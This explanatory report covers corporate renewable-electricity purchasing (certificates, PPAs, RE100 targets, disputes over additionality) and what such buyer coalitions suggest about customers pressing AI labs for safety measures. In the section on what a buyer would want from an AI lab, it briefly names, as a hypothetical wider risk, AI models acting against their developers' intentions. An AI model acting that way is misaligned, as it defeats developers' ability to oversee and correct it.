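# What buyer coalitions for renewable energy teach about demand-side pressure on AI labs

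## How companies buy clean electricity and what a buyer pledge does

A buyer coalition is a group of customers who publicly commit to the same purchasing rule in order to change what their suppliers do. Several hundred large companies have made such a commitment, promising to run entirely on renewable power. Many other customers buy renewable electricity without joining a coalition. *Voluntary Energy Markets* (Jena, 2025) puts voluntary purchases in the United States at about 315 million megawatt-hours (MWh) in 2024, or 8% of the country's retail electricity sales. An average American home uses a little less than one MWh a month.

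Some of this money has helped build wind and solar farms, but some has bought little more than the right to claim an old hydroelectric dam's power as the buyer's own supply. The difference also matters for AI labs, the companies that train and sell access to the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their customers could in principle organise in the same way to ask for safer practices.

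RE100 is the best-known of the electricity coalitions. The non-profit Climate Group launched it in New York in 2014. According to Climate Group's *Join RE100 and future-proof your electricity use*, RE100 has over 440 member companies across 140 markets. Each member commits its whole corporate group to 100% renewable electricity by 2050 at the latest and reports its progress every year through CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental data. The mission stated on Climate Group's *About us* page is to speed the change to zero-carbon grids, which goes beyond cleaning up members' own emissions accounts.

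### Splitting the claim from the power

A company that wants clean electricity can't choose which plant's power reaches its offices. Wind farms, gas plants and coal plants all feed the same wires, and customers draw from the common pool. Nobody can tell which plant supplied a given office because the electrons are physically the same whatever produced them, according to *Renewable Energy Certificates*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

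For every MWh that a renewable plant delivers to the grid, a registry issues one certificate with a unique number and a record of the plant's location, fuel and building date. It is called a renewable energy certificate (REC) in the United States and a guarantee of origin in Europe. EPA's *Renewable Energy Certificates (RECs)* defines the certificate as representing the property rights to the "environmental, social, and other non-power attributes" of that MWh. A wind farm can therefore sell the power and the certificate to different buyers. To claim the renewable electricity, a buyer must own the certificate and retire it so that nobody else can use it. A buyer who receives the power without the certificate has no right to call it renewable.

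The meaning of "attributes" is less clear than the legal language suggests. Offset Guide's *What is a Renewable Energy Certificate?* criticizes sellers for typically leaving the word unspecified. A buyer may easily think it has bought a reduction in emissions, when it has bought a record that a certain MWh came from a certain kind of plant.

### Three ways to buy

The easiest purchase is the unbundled certificate, which a company buys separately from its electricity. The company keeps its ordinary supplier and buys enough certificates from someone else to cover its use, usually over 12 months. It can buy from anywhere in the United States and adjust the quantity each year. EPA's *Retail RECs* notes that customers often cannot tie the purchase to a specific project. Certificates are cheap. *Impacts of Voluntary Renewable Energy Demand on Deployment* (O’Shaughnessy, 2025) reports wholesale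 benchmark prices for nationally traded wind certificates of around $0.50 to $1.50 for much of the past decade, and above $4 at times in 2022.

A utility green tariff ties the buyer more closely to a plant. In many American states, customers pay state-regulated rates and cannot choose their electricity supplier. Utilities there can offer large customers a special rate for power and certificates together from a specific renewable project, often nearby, and charge the cost only to participants. EPA's *Utility Green Tariffs* counts 62 programmes, active or awaiting approval, across 30 states as of October 2023. Most are small and fill up quickly.

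The third way is a power purchase agreement (PPA), a contract, usually for 10 to 20 years, to buy a plant's output at an agreed price. In a physical PPA, the plant sells its power to the company. In a virtual PPA, the plant sells its power on the wholesale market, the company keeps buying electricity from its usual supplier, and the two settle the price difference in cash. If they agree on $40 per MWh and the market price is $30, the company pays the plant $10 per MWh; if the market price is $50, the plant pays the company $10. The plant earns $40 either way. The company normally also gets the certificates, which it needs to claim the renewable power. Some companies sell these certificates where prices are high and buy cheaper ones elsewhere, which EPA calls arbitrage.

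American buyers have moved towards longer commitments. Unbundled certificates led the voluntary market in 2013. By 2023, power purchase agreements (PPAs) had overtaken them, and PPAs and utility contracts together covered about 46% of voluntary sales (O'Shaughnessy, Jena and Salyer, 2025, *Status and Trends in the U.S. Voluntary Power Market*).

### One company, two emissions figures

How a company buys electricity affects the emissions it may report. Most companies that publish their emissions follow the GHG Protocol, a partnership that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development convened in 1998 to write accounting standards for greenhouse gases. Scope 2 emissions are those a company reports for the electricity, steam, heat and cooling it buys. Since 2015, the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance* has required companies to report these emissions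 in two ways if they operate where certificates or supplier contracts are available. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based method uses the contracts and certificates the company holds.

A company that uses 100 MWh a year in the grid region around St. Louis gets its power from a grid where coal supplies 51% of the electricity. EPA's *eGRID Summary Tables 2023* (2025) lists the region's average emissions as 1,248.6 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent per MWh, so the company is responsible for about 57 tonnes a year under the location-based method. If it buys 100 certificates from a wind farm in Oklahoma, for between $50 and $400 at the wholesale prices above, its market-based figure is zero. Its location-based figure is still 57 tonnes because it draws the same power from the same grid. GHG Protocol lets the company choose which figure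 to use for its climate targets.

When the accounting works, the emissions that certificate buyers no longer report appear in other customers' accounts. A customer without certificates or contracts is supposed to use the residual mix, the average emissions of electricity nobody has claimed. Each claimed certificate removes clean electricity from that mix and raises the average. In a GHG Protocol example, a site in Norway, where electricity comes largely from hydropower, reports 100 tonnes by location but 500 tonnes by market because it has to use the residual mix.

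Neither the location-based nor the market-based figure measures how much a purchase changed total emissions. *Does the purchase of renewable energy certificates reduce system emissions?* (Langer and Brander, 2024) gives the example of a company that uses 200 MWh on a grid that emits one tonne per MWh, then signs a PPA for 100 MWh from a plant that would not otherwise exist. The new plant lowers the grid average to 0.89 tonnes per MWh, so the company's location-based figure drops from 200 tonnes to 178. This credits the company with only its share of the reduction, since the average falls for everyone on the grid. If the company then buys 50 certificates from plants that were already running, its location-based figure stays at 178 but its market-based figure falls again, because the market-based method treats new and existing plants alike.

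GHG Protocol is rewriting these rules. After a consultation that drew nearly 1,100 responses, its standards board decided in July 2026 to work on several versions of the market-based method (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026).

### When a purchase changes something

Additionality means that something would not have happened without the purchase. Most people have this test in mind when they ask whether a green purchase "did anything". Nobody can observe additionality directly, because it depends on what would have happened if the company had bought nothing, which researchers have to estimate with a model.

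A purchase can fail the test if it only transfers the right to claim existing clean supply and leaves production unchanged. Langer and Brander found that hydropower accounted for 90% of the certificates German electricity suppliers used in 2017, and 83% came from plants more than 20 years old. Norway alone supplied 47%. The dams would have run anyway, so their owners collected a windfall and Germany's electricity looked greener on paper. Wind and solar have since gained ground, though hydropower still dominates. Buyers have noticed the problem. Microsoft paused its purchases of unbundled certificates from existing renewable projects in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026), which meant giving up a reduction in its Scope 2 figures.

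Displacement occurs when a purchase supports one project and crowds out another that a developer would have built. It is harder to spot because a new plant does appear. For example, a company might back a solar farm whose midday output lowers the price of midday power, making a second solar farm nearby unprofitable. Or the same farm might have found a different customer a month later. In either case, the grid may have no more solar power than it would have had without the purchase.

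### How demand reaches a supplier

The first way a buyer can change a supplier is to pay it more. People disagree about whether income from certificates is large enough to matter. Langer and Brander point out that nearly all the certificates in their German data cost less than €3 per MWh, while wholesale electricity cost around €70 in 2024. By their account, onshore wind and large solar farms became the cheapest sources of new electricity in 2011 and 2015 respectively, so developers would now build many of them without certificate income. Certificate prices have risen since, at least in Britain, where recent estimates run from £4 to £7.

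O'Shaughnessy interprets similar numbers differently. Renewable developers earn a median annual return of about 2%, so a few percent more revenue could change how much the industry builds even if it doesn't determine whether any single project goes ahead. He estimates that voluntary certificates raised the revenue of the projects that sold them by 8–14% between 2014 and 2023, and he assumes that each 1% rise in revenue increases supply by 2–3%. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the certificates led to 17–43% of the renewable deployment that state mandates did not require.

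The result of that calculation depends mostly on the supply response, which is based on one earlier study of the certificates that suppliers buy to comply with state law. O'Shaughnessy says the market "drove" these plants, meaning that buyers' money went into them. He does not claim that the plants would have gone unbuilt without it. EPA commissioned his study for its Green Power Partnership, a programme that encourages this kind of buying. The study makes a fair case that certificate money is not simply wasted, but it cannot settle whether the purchases are additional.

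A buyer can also lower the supplier's financing risk. A wind or solar farm costs a lot to build and little to run, so the developer has to raise most of the money before it sells any power. Lenders and investors want to know what the plant will earn, and a 15-year contract at a fixed price makes its revenue more predictable. More than 90% of the large renewable capacity that came online in the United States in 2023 had some form of long-term contract, O'Shaughnessy notes, and at least 230 voluntary buyers had signed contracts for about 72 gigawatts of wind and solar by the end of 2024. A contract can therefore do far more for a developer than the same company's certificate purchases, although displacement remains possible if a utility or another company would have signed instead. A public pledge also gives developers reason to expect customers in ten years, but it is weaker than a contract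 because a bank cannot enforce it.

Buyers can also influence technology and rules, and this influence does not depend on any one plant. A large buyer can pay above the market price for a technology that is still expensive, which gives its makers the orders they need to improve it. A coalition can also lobby to change rules. China's official certificates once had no expiry date, and a project could issue both a certificate and a carbon credit for the same electricity, so two parties could claim the same benefit. RE100 staff pressed the Chinese authorities on both problems from 2017, and in May 2025 the two sides announced that the system met RE100's criteria. This account comes from Climate Group's *Unlocking corporate leadership on renewables* (2026), a report on the organisation's own successes, and it does not show what China would have changed without the pressure.

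### What a buyer would want from an AI lab

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known AI labs. A lab trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips. It usually keeps the model on computers it owns or rents, and sells access to it. A business might pay a monthly fee for each employee who uses a chat assistant, or connect its own software to the model and pay by the amount of text the model processes and generates. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, but customers of the leading labs mostly pay for access without getting a copy of the model.

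"AI safety" can mean two things to such a customer. One is that the product is safe to use, meaning it does not leak confidential files, invent facts in a contract or delete a database by mistake. A company has every reason to insist on this for its own sake. The other is that the lab limits the harm its models could do to everyone else, for instance by helping criminals break into computer systems or by acting against their developers' intentions. A safety measure is a specific practice that lowers these wider risks, such as letting outside experts test a model before release. A company that asks for such measures is in much the same position as a buyer of clean power, because most of the benefit goes to other people and the product may look the same whether or not the lab adopted the measures.

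Unlike an electricity buyer, a company buying AI knows which lab supplies it, so it needs no certificate to identify its supplier. It still needs a way to find out what the lab did before the sale, and a reason to think that its money or its signature on a pledge affected the lab's decision. Electricity pledges have been tried at scale, and researchers have argued for years over what they achieved. Which parts of those pledges changed what suppliers did, and would those parts work on AI labs?

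## What RE100 members promised, bought and reported

A company that joins RE100 makes a promise about its own electricity use but does not commit to paying for a new plant. Any effect on electricity suppliers therefore depends on which purchases RE100 accepts and which of those its members choose.

### Who can join, and by when

RE100 recruits large buyers, normally companies that use at least 0.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, about as much as 9,000 American homes. RE100's *Joining Criteria* make exceptions for smaller companies that have a well-known brand or are willing to help lobby governments in countries RE100 has made a priority. A member's commitment also covers any business in which it owns at least half. Companies that work only in fossil fuels, airlines, munitions, gambling or tobacco cannot join. Power companies are also excluded, which keeps RE100 a group of customers.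 Members must agree not to lobby for fossil fuels or against renewable electricity.

Until March 2025, applicants could choose any target year up to 2050 (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2026). New members must now aim for 2040 at the latest, with interim targets of at least 70% by 2030 and 90% by 2035. RE100 may still accept a target year between 2041 and 2050 from a company based in Asia, Africa or South America, in which case it asks for 60% by 2030 and 90% by 2040. RE100's technical FAQs (2025) still list 2050 as the latest target year for members in general.

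RE100 advises applicants to choose a target year based on what they could achieve if renewable power became easier to buy. The targets are partly a message to governments, so some members will probably miss theirs. The joining criteria set no fine for missing a target. RE100 publishes each member's progress every year, and its advisory committee can hear an unsuitable company's case and then recommend that it leave. Members can also change their target year. In the 2024 reporting round, fifteen companies said they had done so, eight to an earlier year and seven to a later one.

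### What counts as a renewable purchase

Members can count electricity they generate themselves, physical and virtual power purchase agreements, renewable contracts with an ordinary electricity supplier, unbundled certificates, and renewable power that a grid delivers to its customers by default. Each purchase has to come from the same market as the electricity use it covers, so a company cannot use European certificates for a factory in South Korea. If a country has no renewable electricity on sale, the company misses its target there, and RE100 treats this as a failure of the market. RE100 is much looser about timing and asks only that the purchase be "reasonably close" in date to the company's use, so a member can count solar power generated on a sunny afternoon against electricity it used at night.

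Nuclear power does not count toward RE100 members' targets, partly because few people would call it renewable. RE100 also argues in its FAQs that a customer's purchase is unlikely to lead to a new reactor, because reactors take a long time to build and need public subsidy. If RE100 counted nuclear power, its members would get closer to their targets without changing anything on the grid.

The same argument applies to an old dam, and RE100 accepted electricity from plants of any age for years. It consulted on a 15-year limit in 2022 (RE100, 2022) and adopted it that October, with effect from January 2024, according to the trade publication Greenfact (2022). Members must now buy electricity from plants built or re-equipped in the past 15 years, with two main exceptions (RE100, 2026). A company can cover up to 15% of its total consumption from older plants, and some contracts that began before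 2024 still count.

Starting with the reports members file in 2027, RE100 will also stop counting electricity from plants that burn renewable fuel together with coal, and it will recognise a claim only if the company has cancelled a certificate for it.

### Reported and recognised progress

RE100 publishes members' figures in an annual disclosure report. In June 2026, the newest edition on RE100's *Our publications* page was the 2024 report, released in May 2025 (RE100 2025). Most of its data cover electricity that members used in 2023. RE100 asked 424 companies for figures and 405 supplied them. Together they used 545 TWh, which is about 2% of the world's electricity and more than Germany uses. By the time the report came out, RE100 had 442 members using 583 TWh a year. In May 2026, Climate Group gave rounder figures of more than 400 members and more than 500 TWh.

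The 405 companies reported that 53% of their electricity, or 289 TWh, was renewable. RE100 recognised 42%, or 231 TWh. A year earlier the two figures were 50% and 39%. RE100 recognises a claim only if the company used an acceptable kind of purchase and disclosed how much electricity it used in the country concerned. A company that buys more certificates than it needs in one market gets no credit for the surplus.

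The gap between what members reported and what RE100 could confirm was widest among companies that claimed to have reached 100% renewable electricity. Seventy-eight members, which together used 96 TWh, made that claim, but RE100 could confirm it for only 32, which used 4 TWh. Missing paperwork explains most of the difference. Eight companies, which together used 57 TWh, did not break down their electricity use by country, and Alphabet, Anheuser-Busch InBev, Microsoft and Starbucks used nearly all of that electricity. These companies may well have bought everything they claimed, but outsiders could not tell whether a surplus in one country was making up for a shortage in another, which RE100's rules forbid.

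RE100 has decided to stop publishing members' self-reported figures, starting with its 2025 edition, and to publish only the figures it recognises. Under its July 2026 guidance, a member that wants RE100 to endorse its claim to have met its target must use the recognised percentage and describe any obstacles it faced. This gives RE100 some control over how its name is used, but a member can still advertise itself as 100% renewable without asking for an endorsement.

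The kinds of purchase behind the totals have also changed. The table shows the renewable electricity, in TWh, that members reported in the last three editions of the report.

| Type of purchase | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbundled certificates | 73 | 96 | 108 |
| Contracts with electricity suppliers | 36 | 56 | 79 |
| Power purchase agreements | 64 | 73 | 75 |
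| Own generation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Default supply from the grid | 5 | 5 | 7 |

PPAs grew in volume but fell from 35% of the total to 27%. RE100 attributes the fall in share to its expansion in Asia, where such contracts are often hard to get. South Korea is the most difficult market. Of the members that operate there, 38% reported obstacles to buying renewable power, and only 4% had reached 100% renewable power there.

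RE100 also followed the 305 companies that reported in all three editions, and their results show that newcomers do not explain the whole change. These companies' electricity use grew by more than 12% in two years. The renewable share they reported rose from 48% to 58%, but the share that RE100 recognised rose only from 41% to 44%. Most of the extra renewable electricity came from unbundled certificates and supplier contracts, while PPAs contributed little more than before. At least 88 of the 305 companies had gone through a merger, takeover or sale in the meantime, so some of the movement reflects changes in what they owned.

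The age limit may have had some effect before it came into force. Members bought 63% of their renewable electricity from plants less than 15 years old, up from 53% a year earlier, and RE100 suggests that companies were preparing for the new rule. Better reporting could account for part of the rise, since members disclosed the plant's opening date for 73% of purchases, up from 52%. The average age of plants in the data also rose, from 11 years to 13.

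### A small share of the world's electricity

RE100's worldwide totals can hide large differences between countries. A purchase in Norway, which has had abundant hydropower for decades, is unlikely to change much, while a large new customer for wind power in South Africa could make a big difference. Companies usually keep their electricity use in each country confidential, so Egli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated it in *The contribution of corporate initiatives to global renewable electricity deployment*. They used the 185 members with available data, which made up 88% of the membership in December 2019 and used 227 TWh in 2018. They divided each company's total among the countries where it operated, using indicators of how its business was spread.

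The companies operated in 129 countries and territories, which produce 96% of the world's electricity, and used 0.9% of the electricity generated there. Their share was highest in the United Kingdom (5%), Ireland (3.8%) and the Netherlands (3.4%). Even if every member had switched completely to renewable power, the direct effect on the world's electricity would have been small. RE100 has since grown, but the 231 TWh it recognised in its 2024 edition is still under 1% of global generation.

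Members could matter more in places with little renewable power. Egli and colleagues estimated that RE100 companies in Hong Kong, Puerto Rico and Saudi Arabia used more electricity than all the local renewable plants produced. Members there could not meet their targets from local supply unless somebody built more of it. They also projected that, up to 2030, national renewable generation would grow faster than members' purchases in seven industrialised countries, including the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, and more slowly in 13 others, mostly emerging economies such as Mexico and Thailand. All these country figures depend on the quality of the underlying indicators, and the estimates for small territories are probably the least reliable.

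Egli and colleagues also sorted members' 2018 purchases by how directly each was tied to new local generation. Unbundled certificates made up 45%, self-generation and PPAs 36%, and renewable offers from utilities or the ordinary grid mix the remaining 19%. They consider self-generation and PPAs likely to have had a direct and additional effect, although they note that the PPAs include virtual ones, which involve no physical delivery to the buyer. They based this ranking on reasoning about each kind of purchase and did not test whether any particular plant would have gone ahead without the buyer.

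### Targets without milestones

Of the 185 companies, 113 reported no interim target before 2050. Such a company could buy no additional renewable electricity for decades, switch entirely to renewables in the final year, and still keep its promise.

Suppose a company uses 1 TWh a year, got 20% of it from renewable sources in 2020 and has promised 100% by 2050. If it raises that share by the same amount each year, it will reach about 47% in 2030. If it waits until 2050 to raise it, it will still be at 20% in 2030 and will have bought almost 1.5 TWh less renewable electricity by then than if it had improved steadily.

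Egli and colleagues made this comparison for all the members in their data, allowing for growth in electricity use and including any interim targets companies had set. Between 2020 and 2030, the two paths differed by 361 TWh in total, more than all RE100 members used in 2021. That much renewable power would have avoided about 14 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if it had replaced European gas plants, and about 33 million tonnes if it had replaced coal.

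The 361 TWh measures how much delay the pledge allowed, but members did not wait. The renewable share they reported rose from 41% for 2018 to 53% in the 2024 edition, though the membership changed over that time. RE100 has since removed much of the room for delay by making interim targets a condition of joining. A company that joins today with a 2040 target has to commit to 70% by 2030, which is soon enough that its current managers have to plan for it.

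### How certificates produce reported cuts

Many RE100 members also have an emissions target. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) approves such targets if they are in line with scenarios that limit global warming. *Quantitative evaluation of large corporate climate action initiatives shows mixed progress* (Ruiz Manuel and Blok, 2023) studied 102 of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, all of which belonged to SBTi, RE100 or both. The data came from the companies' public reports and their answers to CDP for 2015 to 2019.

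The companies' combined Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions fell by 35.6% over those four years. Scope 1 emissions come from fuel that a company burns itself. By this combined measure, the companies were generally on course for less than 2°C of warming. However, most of the cuts within companies' own operations came from eight heavy emitters, all SBTi members outside RE100. Every RE100 company in the sample cut its emissions only by buying renewable energy.

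Ruiz Manuel and Blok found that 71% of this renewable energy came from low-impact kinds of purchase or from purchases whose type the company did not disclose. Some of the undisclosed purchases could have been long-term contracts with new plants. Financial firms, for example, could no longer state how they bought their power after CDP changed its questionnaire. The 71% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share from low-impact purchases. Three-quarters of the companies had their emissions figures verified only at a lower level of assurance, which usually means that an auditor asks questions and reviews documents without giving a positive opinion on the result.

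The NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, was harsher in its 2022 review of 25 companies with net-zero targets. According to Ruiz Manuel and Blok, it found low transparency, omitted supply-chain emissions, poor-quality carbon offsets and poor renewable purchasing.

In a 2022 study, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues estimated how much certificates contributed to such reported progress. They examined 115 companies with SBTi-approved targets, 89% of which had used certificates to claim reductions. Between 2015 and 2019, the companies reported a 31% fall in emissions from purchased energy, fast enough to match the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal. The researchers judged that two-thirds of this fall came from certificates that most likely led to no additional renewable power. They treated certificates from PPAs separately, because such contracts tend to increase generation.

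The companies together reported a 31% fall in emissions between 2015 and 2019, but a more realistic figure, without the doubtful certificates, was about 10%. That smaller fall came mainly from grids becoming cleaner, and the companies' growing electricity use offset part of it. This is roughly what the location-based method measures. Matthew Brander of the University of Edinburgh, one of the researchers, expected some exaggeration but was surprised by its scale, according to University of Edinburgh Business School's *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022).

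The rules of the market-based method allow companies to report the larger cut. The two-thirds estimate depends on the judgement that ordinary certificates have no effect, which some researchers dispute. The difference between the accounting methods is less controversial, and it has persisted. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Emission Impossible* (2026) showed that American public companies' Scope 2 emissions had fallen since 2021 under both methods, but more sharply under the market-based one.

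### Old Norwegian dams

The clearest case of relabelling is German electricity suppliers buying Norwegian hydropower certificates. For example, a German factory's supplier might buy certificates from a Norwegian dam that opened in 1965. If the factory uses 100,000 MWh a year and the German grid emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the factory's location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes a year.

The dam's owner keeps selling its power to customers in Norway and sells 100,000 guarantees of origin to the factory. The factory pays €300,000, or €3 each, which is near the top of the price range in Langer and Brander's German data. The factory's market-based emissions drop from 40,000 tonnes to zero.

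The power plants in both countries run as before. The sale would lower emissions only if the €300,000 led someone to build a plant they would not have built otherwise, and paying the owner of a 60-year-old dam is a very indirect way to do that.

Bjørn, Gebara and Brander (2025) argue that people often conflate three separate questions about certificates: additionality, deliverability and double counting. If a German factory buys certificates from an old Norwegian dam, they can do badly on all three. The purchase adds no new generation, and there may be no spare transmission capacity to Germany when the factory needs the power. A Norwegian company without certificates should calculate its emissions from the residual mix. If it uses the local average instead, it also reports almost no emissions, and the same hydropower is counted twice.

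Before RE100 introduced its age limit, the German factory could have covered all its electricity with the dam's certificates. Now it can count them for only 15% of its consumption, or 15,000 MWh, unless an exemption applies. RE100's market boundary rule would not have limited the factory this way, because it treats most of Europe, including Norway, as a single market. The dam's owner can still sell to the many companies outside RE100. S&P Global put European demand for guarantees of origin at 860 TWh in 2025, up 6%, which is about eight times the volume of unbundled certificates that all RE100 members reported buying worldwide in the 2024 edition.

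In *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) recalculated the Scope 2 emissions of 206 companies, counting certificates only if they came from a nearby, recently built plant and were bought through a PPA. The companies had more than doubled their certificate purchases between their base year, typically 2019, and 2022. Under all three restrictions, their combined reduction in Scope 2 emissions shrank only from 21% to 17%, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%.

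The correction is far smaller than the drop from 31% to 10% in the 2022 study. The two studies used different companies, years and tests, so the comparison does not show that certificates improved. However, a small group of companies did improve theirs by replacing certificates that would fail the tests with ones that would pass, and these companies would look better under the stricter rules.

### The dispute over certificates

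The effect of buying certificates from a newer wind farm is harder to judge, because the extra income might encourage its developer to build another. Researchers often estimate this effect with computer models of an electricity system. They model which plants investors would build to meet demand at the lowest cost, with and without certificate buyers, and compare the results.

*Does the purchase of voluntary renewable energy certificates lead to emission reductions?* (2024), a review by Langer, Brander and colleagues, covered eight such modelling studies. The reviewers obtained output data from five, so they could compare those results on the same measures. Annual matching, in which a company buys as much clean electricity over a year as it uses, did not lead to significant emission reductions when the models included recent government policies. Neither did emissions matching, in which a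 company buys clean power wherever it is estimated to avoid as many emissions as the company's own use causes.

Both results were due to displacement, because buyers spent almost all their money on the cheapest renewable source, which developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching with contracts for new local plants worked much better and reduced emissions significantly.

Eric O'Shaughnessy, who estimated the effect of the whole voluntary market for EPA, has objected to the wider conclusions people draw from this research. In his October 2024 article, *Categorical Claims about Voluntary Renewable Energy Actions are Not Supported by Categorical Evidence*, he argues that the evidence comes from particular settings with exceptional market conditions and cannot support a verdict on certificates in general, according to Center for Resource Solutions' *Impact of Voluntary Demand for Renewable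 Energy*. In his 2025 study for EPA, he argued that the conclusion of the review by Langer and colleagues conflicts with what people in the industry believe about voluntary demand.

He has also interviewed developers, investors, power producers and buyers' organisations. They told him that certificate income is critical to getting projects built, that a certificate's price is a poor guide to its effect, and that other customers could not easily replace voluntary demand. They described the effect of unbundled certificates as indirect. The interviews are useful evidence of how developers make decisions, which models simplify heavily, but that evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the trade. The Center for Resource Solutions, which published the summary, also has a stake because it certifies renewable electricity products.

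The University of Edinburgh Business School published a critique of the EPA study in March 2025. Brander works there, so the exchange is partly between O'Shaughnessy and researchers whose work he had criticised. O'Shaughnessy suggests that certificate income can strengthen a developer or the whole industry even when it goes to projects that were already profitable. The critique questions whether a company that wants to maximise profit would spend that income on other projects that lose money. It also argues that his method assumes its conclusion, because it starts from the premise that money going into a market must produce some result.

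The objection about profit is strong when certificate money goes only to plants that are already comfortably profitable, but weaker for projects near break-even, where a few percent more revenue could decide whether a bank lends. Those projects are hard to identify, so O'Shaughnessy prefers to look at the market as a whole. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many projects are near break-even.

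His point about particular settings also has some merit. The review's negative result assumes that government policies are in place and that investors already want to build cheap wind and solar. Those assumptions fit the United States and much of Europe better than a country where developers struggle to find any customer willing to sign a contract. For new plants, it is unclear whether a developer that lost one corporate buyer would soon have found another.

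## When a long-term contract gets a power plant built

Developers look for a long-term buyer before they build a wind or solar farm because nearly all of its costs come at the start. The owner of a gas plant spends much of its money on fuel and can buy less when power is cheap, but the owner of a wind farm has to earn back the upfront cost over 20 years or more, at prices nobody knows yet.

The developer first secures land, permits and a grid connection, and estimates how much the site will produce. It then signs a contract with a customer and takes it to banks and investors. Construction starts once they have committed the money. Shareholders get only what is left after the banks are paid, so they want a higher return. Borrowing a larger share of the project's cost therefore makes the project cheaper. *Corporate Power Purchase Agreements and Renewable Energy Growth* (Backstrom, Gillenwater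 and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that financing makes up 12–37% of the total cost of solar projects in Germany and 50% in developing countries. Lowering the risk for lenders saves about twice as much as lowering it for shareholders.

### What a bank will lend against

Suppose a developer plans a 100-megawatt (MW) wind farm that will produce 350,000 MWh a year and cost $4 million a year to run, leaving tax credits aside. If the farm sells its power on the wholesale market at an average of $40 per MWh, it earns $10 million a year after running costs. But prices could stay at $25 for years, leaving only $4.75 million a year, and a cautious bank would base its loan on that lower income. If the bank limits annual loan payments to three-quarters of that amount, the developer can borrow about $35 million over 15 years at 6% interest.

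Now a company offers a 15-year PPA at $36. The developer gives up $4 per MWh on average, but it can expect $8.6 million a year whatever the market price. On the same terms, the bank will lend about $63 million. The company now bears the price risk, and would pay the wind farm almost $4 million a year if the market price dropped to $25.

The buyer's credit also matters to the bank. When the customer is as creditworthy as Google, the developer "literally takes the power purchase agreement to the bank", according to *Paths to Scalable Carbon Neutrality for MIT* (2019).

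Selling certificates year by year helps the same developer much less. At $2.10 each, a typical price around 2010, the wind farm's certificates would bring in $735,000 a year, or about $18 million over 25 years. But certificate buyers have rarely signed for more than three years, and a three-year contract guarantees only $2.2 million. The rest depends on later demand for certificates, so a bank has little reason to lend against it. Once the turbines are built, they cost so little to run that the owner will keep running them with or without the certificate income.

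O'Shaughnessy counts long-term certificate contracts among the purchases that can help a developer raise money, but few buyers sign them. EPA data suggest that only about 15% of unbundled certificate sales come from contracts longer than a year.

*Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) builds this reasoning into a model in which a data-centre operator chooses how to buy renewable power and developers decide whether to build. In the model, unbundled certificates lead to essentially no new plants. PPAs do better because they make the developer's revenue more certain, and renewable plants with storage at the data centre do best. This ranking depends on the assumption that uncertain revenue makes financing more expensive, so the model makes the argument for contracts explicit but does not test it.

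### Certificates and 248 wind farms

A financial model can estimate whether certificate income would have changed the decision to build a particular plant. Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein (2014), in *Additionality of Wind Energy Investments in the U.S. Voluntary Green Power Market*, did this for 248 American wind farms from the 2011 register of Green-e, a programme that certified about 65% of the country's voluntary green power market at the time.

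They estimated each farm's output from hourly wind data for its location, and raised the results a little because developers pick the windiest spots. Then they worked out the price per MWh at which the farm would just repay its investors over 25 years. This is the price that makes the net present value (NPV) zero:

NPV = Σ (revenueₙ − costₙ) / (1 + r)ⁿ = 0, for years n = 1 to 25

Here r is the yearly return investors require, so income in year 20 counts for much less than income next year. The calculation included a federal tax credit of $21 per MWh for the first ten years. The farm was profitable without certificate income if its break-even price was below the average wholesale price in its state.

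Gillenwater and colleagues then added the certificate income, at $2.10 per MWh in most of the country and $6.70 in the West. If investors could count on those prices for all 25 years, a small number of farms would move from loss to profit. But investors had said in earlier research that they usually value certificate income at zero unless they have a firm contract for it when they decide to build. With only three years of income, the effect was too small to see on a graph. An earlier paper, *Probabilistic decision model of wind power investment* (Gillenwater, 2013), simulated a typical wind investor's decision, drawing on interviews with people in the industry. It also found that voluntary certificates were unlikely to have changed what investors did.

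The model showed a loss for some farms that developers had in fact built. These farms may have been cheaper than average or had better customers for their certificates. Many states require electricity suppliers to buy renewable power, and those suppliers do sign long contracts. Nearly all the farms (95.7%) could sell into an active state market, and the average farm qualified in about seven states. Green-e's registered capacity was three to four times what the whole voluntary market needed. Gillenwater and colleagues concluded that owners sold leftover certificates to voluntary buyers, and that the United States would have had about as much wind power without those buyers.

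This is good evidence about short-term certificate sales from wind farms, most of which opened between 2004 and 2010. It does not cover PPAs or solar power. Modeling one project at a time also leaves out effects on developers as a group, such as a large green power market making banks more comfortable lending to the whole industry.

Higher certificate prices since then barely affect the comparison with O'Shaughnessy's work, because his average price for 2014 to 2023 was between $2.20 and $3.70. The two analyses differ mainly on whether developers and investors act on certificate income.

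### From certificate prices to a quarter of new renewables

O'Shaughnessy looks at the whole industry and estimates that voluntary demand drove 7–25% of American renewable deployment between 2014 and 2023, excluding hydropower. The low end counts only income from certificates, including those sold as part of a PPA. The high end attributes all electricity under long-term voluntary contracts to voluntary demand, and uses certificate income only for the remaining sales.

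| Step | Certificate income only | Certificate income plus contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Average certificate price per MWh | $2.2 to $3.7 | $1.7 to $3.4 |
| As a share of the average PPA price, $25.8 | 8.4% to 14.4% | 6.7% to 13.3% |
| Multiplied by a supply response of 2 to 3 | 16.8% to 43.2% | 13.5% to 39.8% |
| Multiplied by sales, in million MWh | 1,558, giving 262 to 673 | 1,028, giving 138 to 408 |
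| Contracted sales added in full, in million MWh | none | 530 |
| Share of deployment outside state mandates | 17% to 43% | 43% to 60% |
| Share of all deployment (multiplied by 41%) | 7% to 18% | 18% to 25% |

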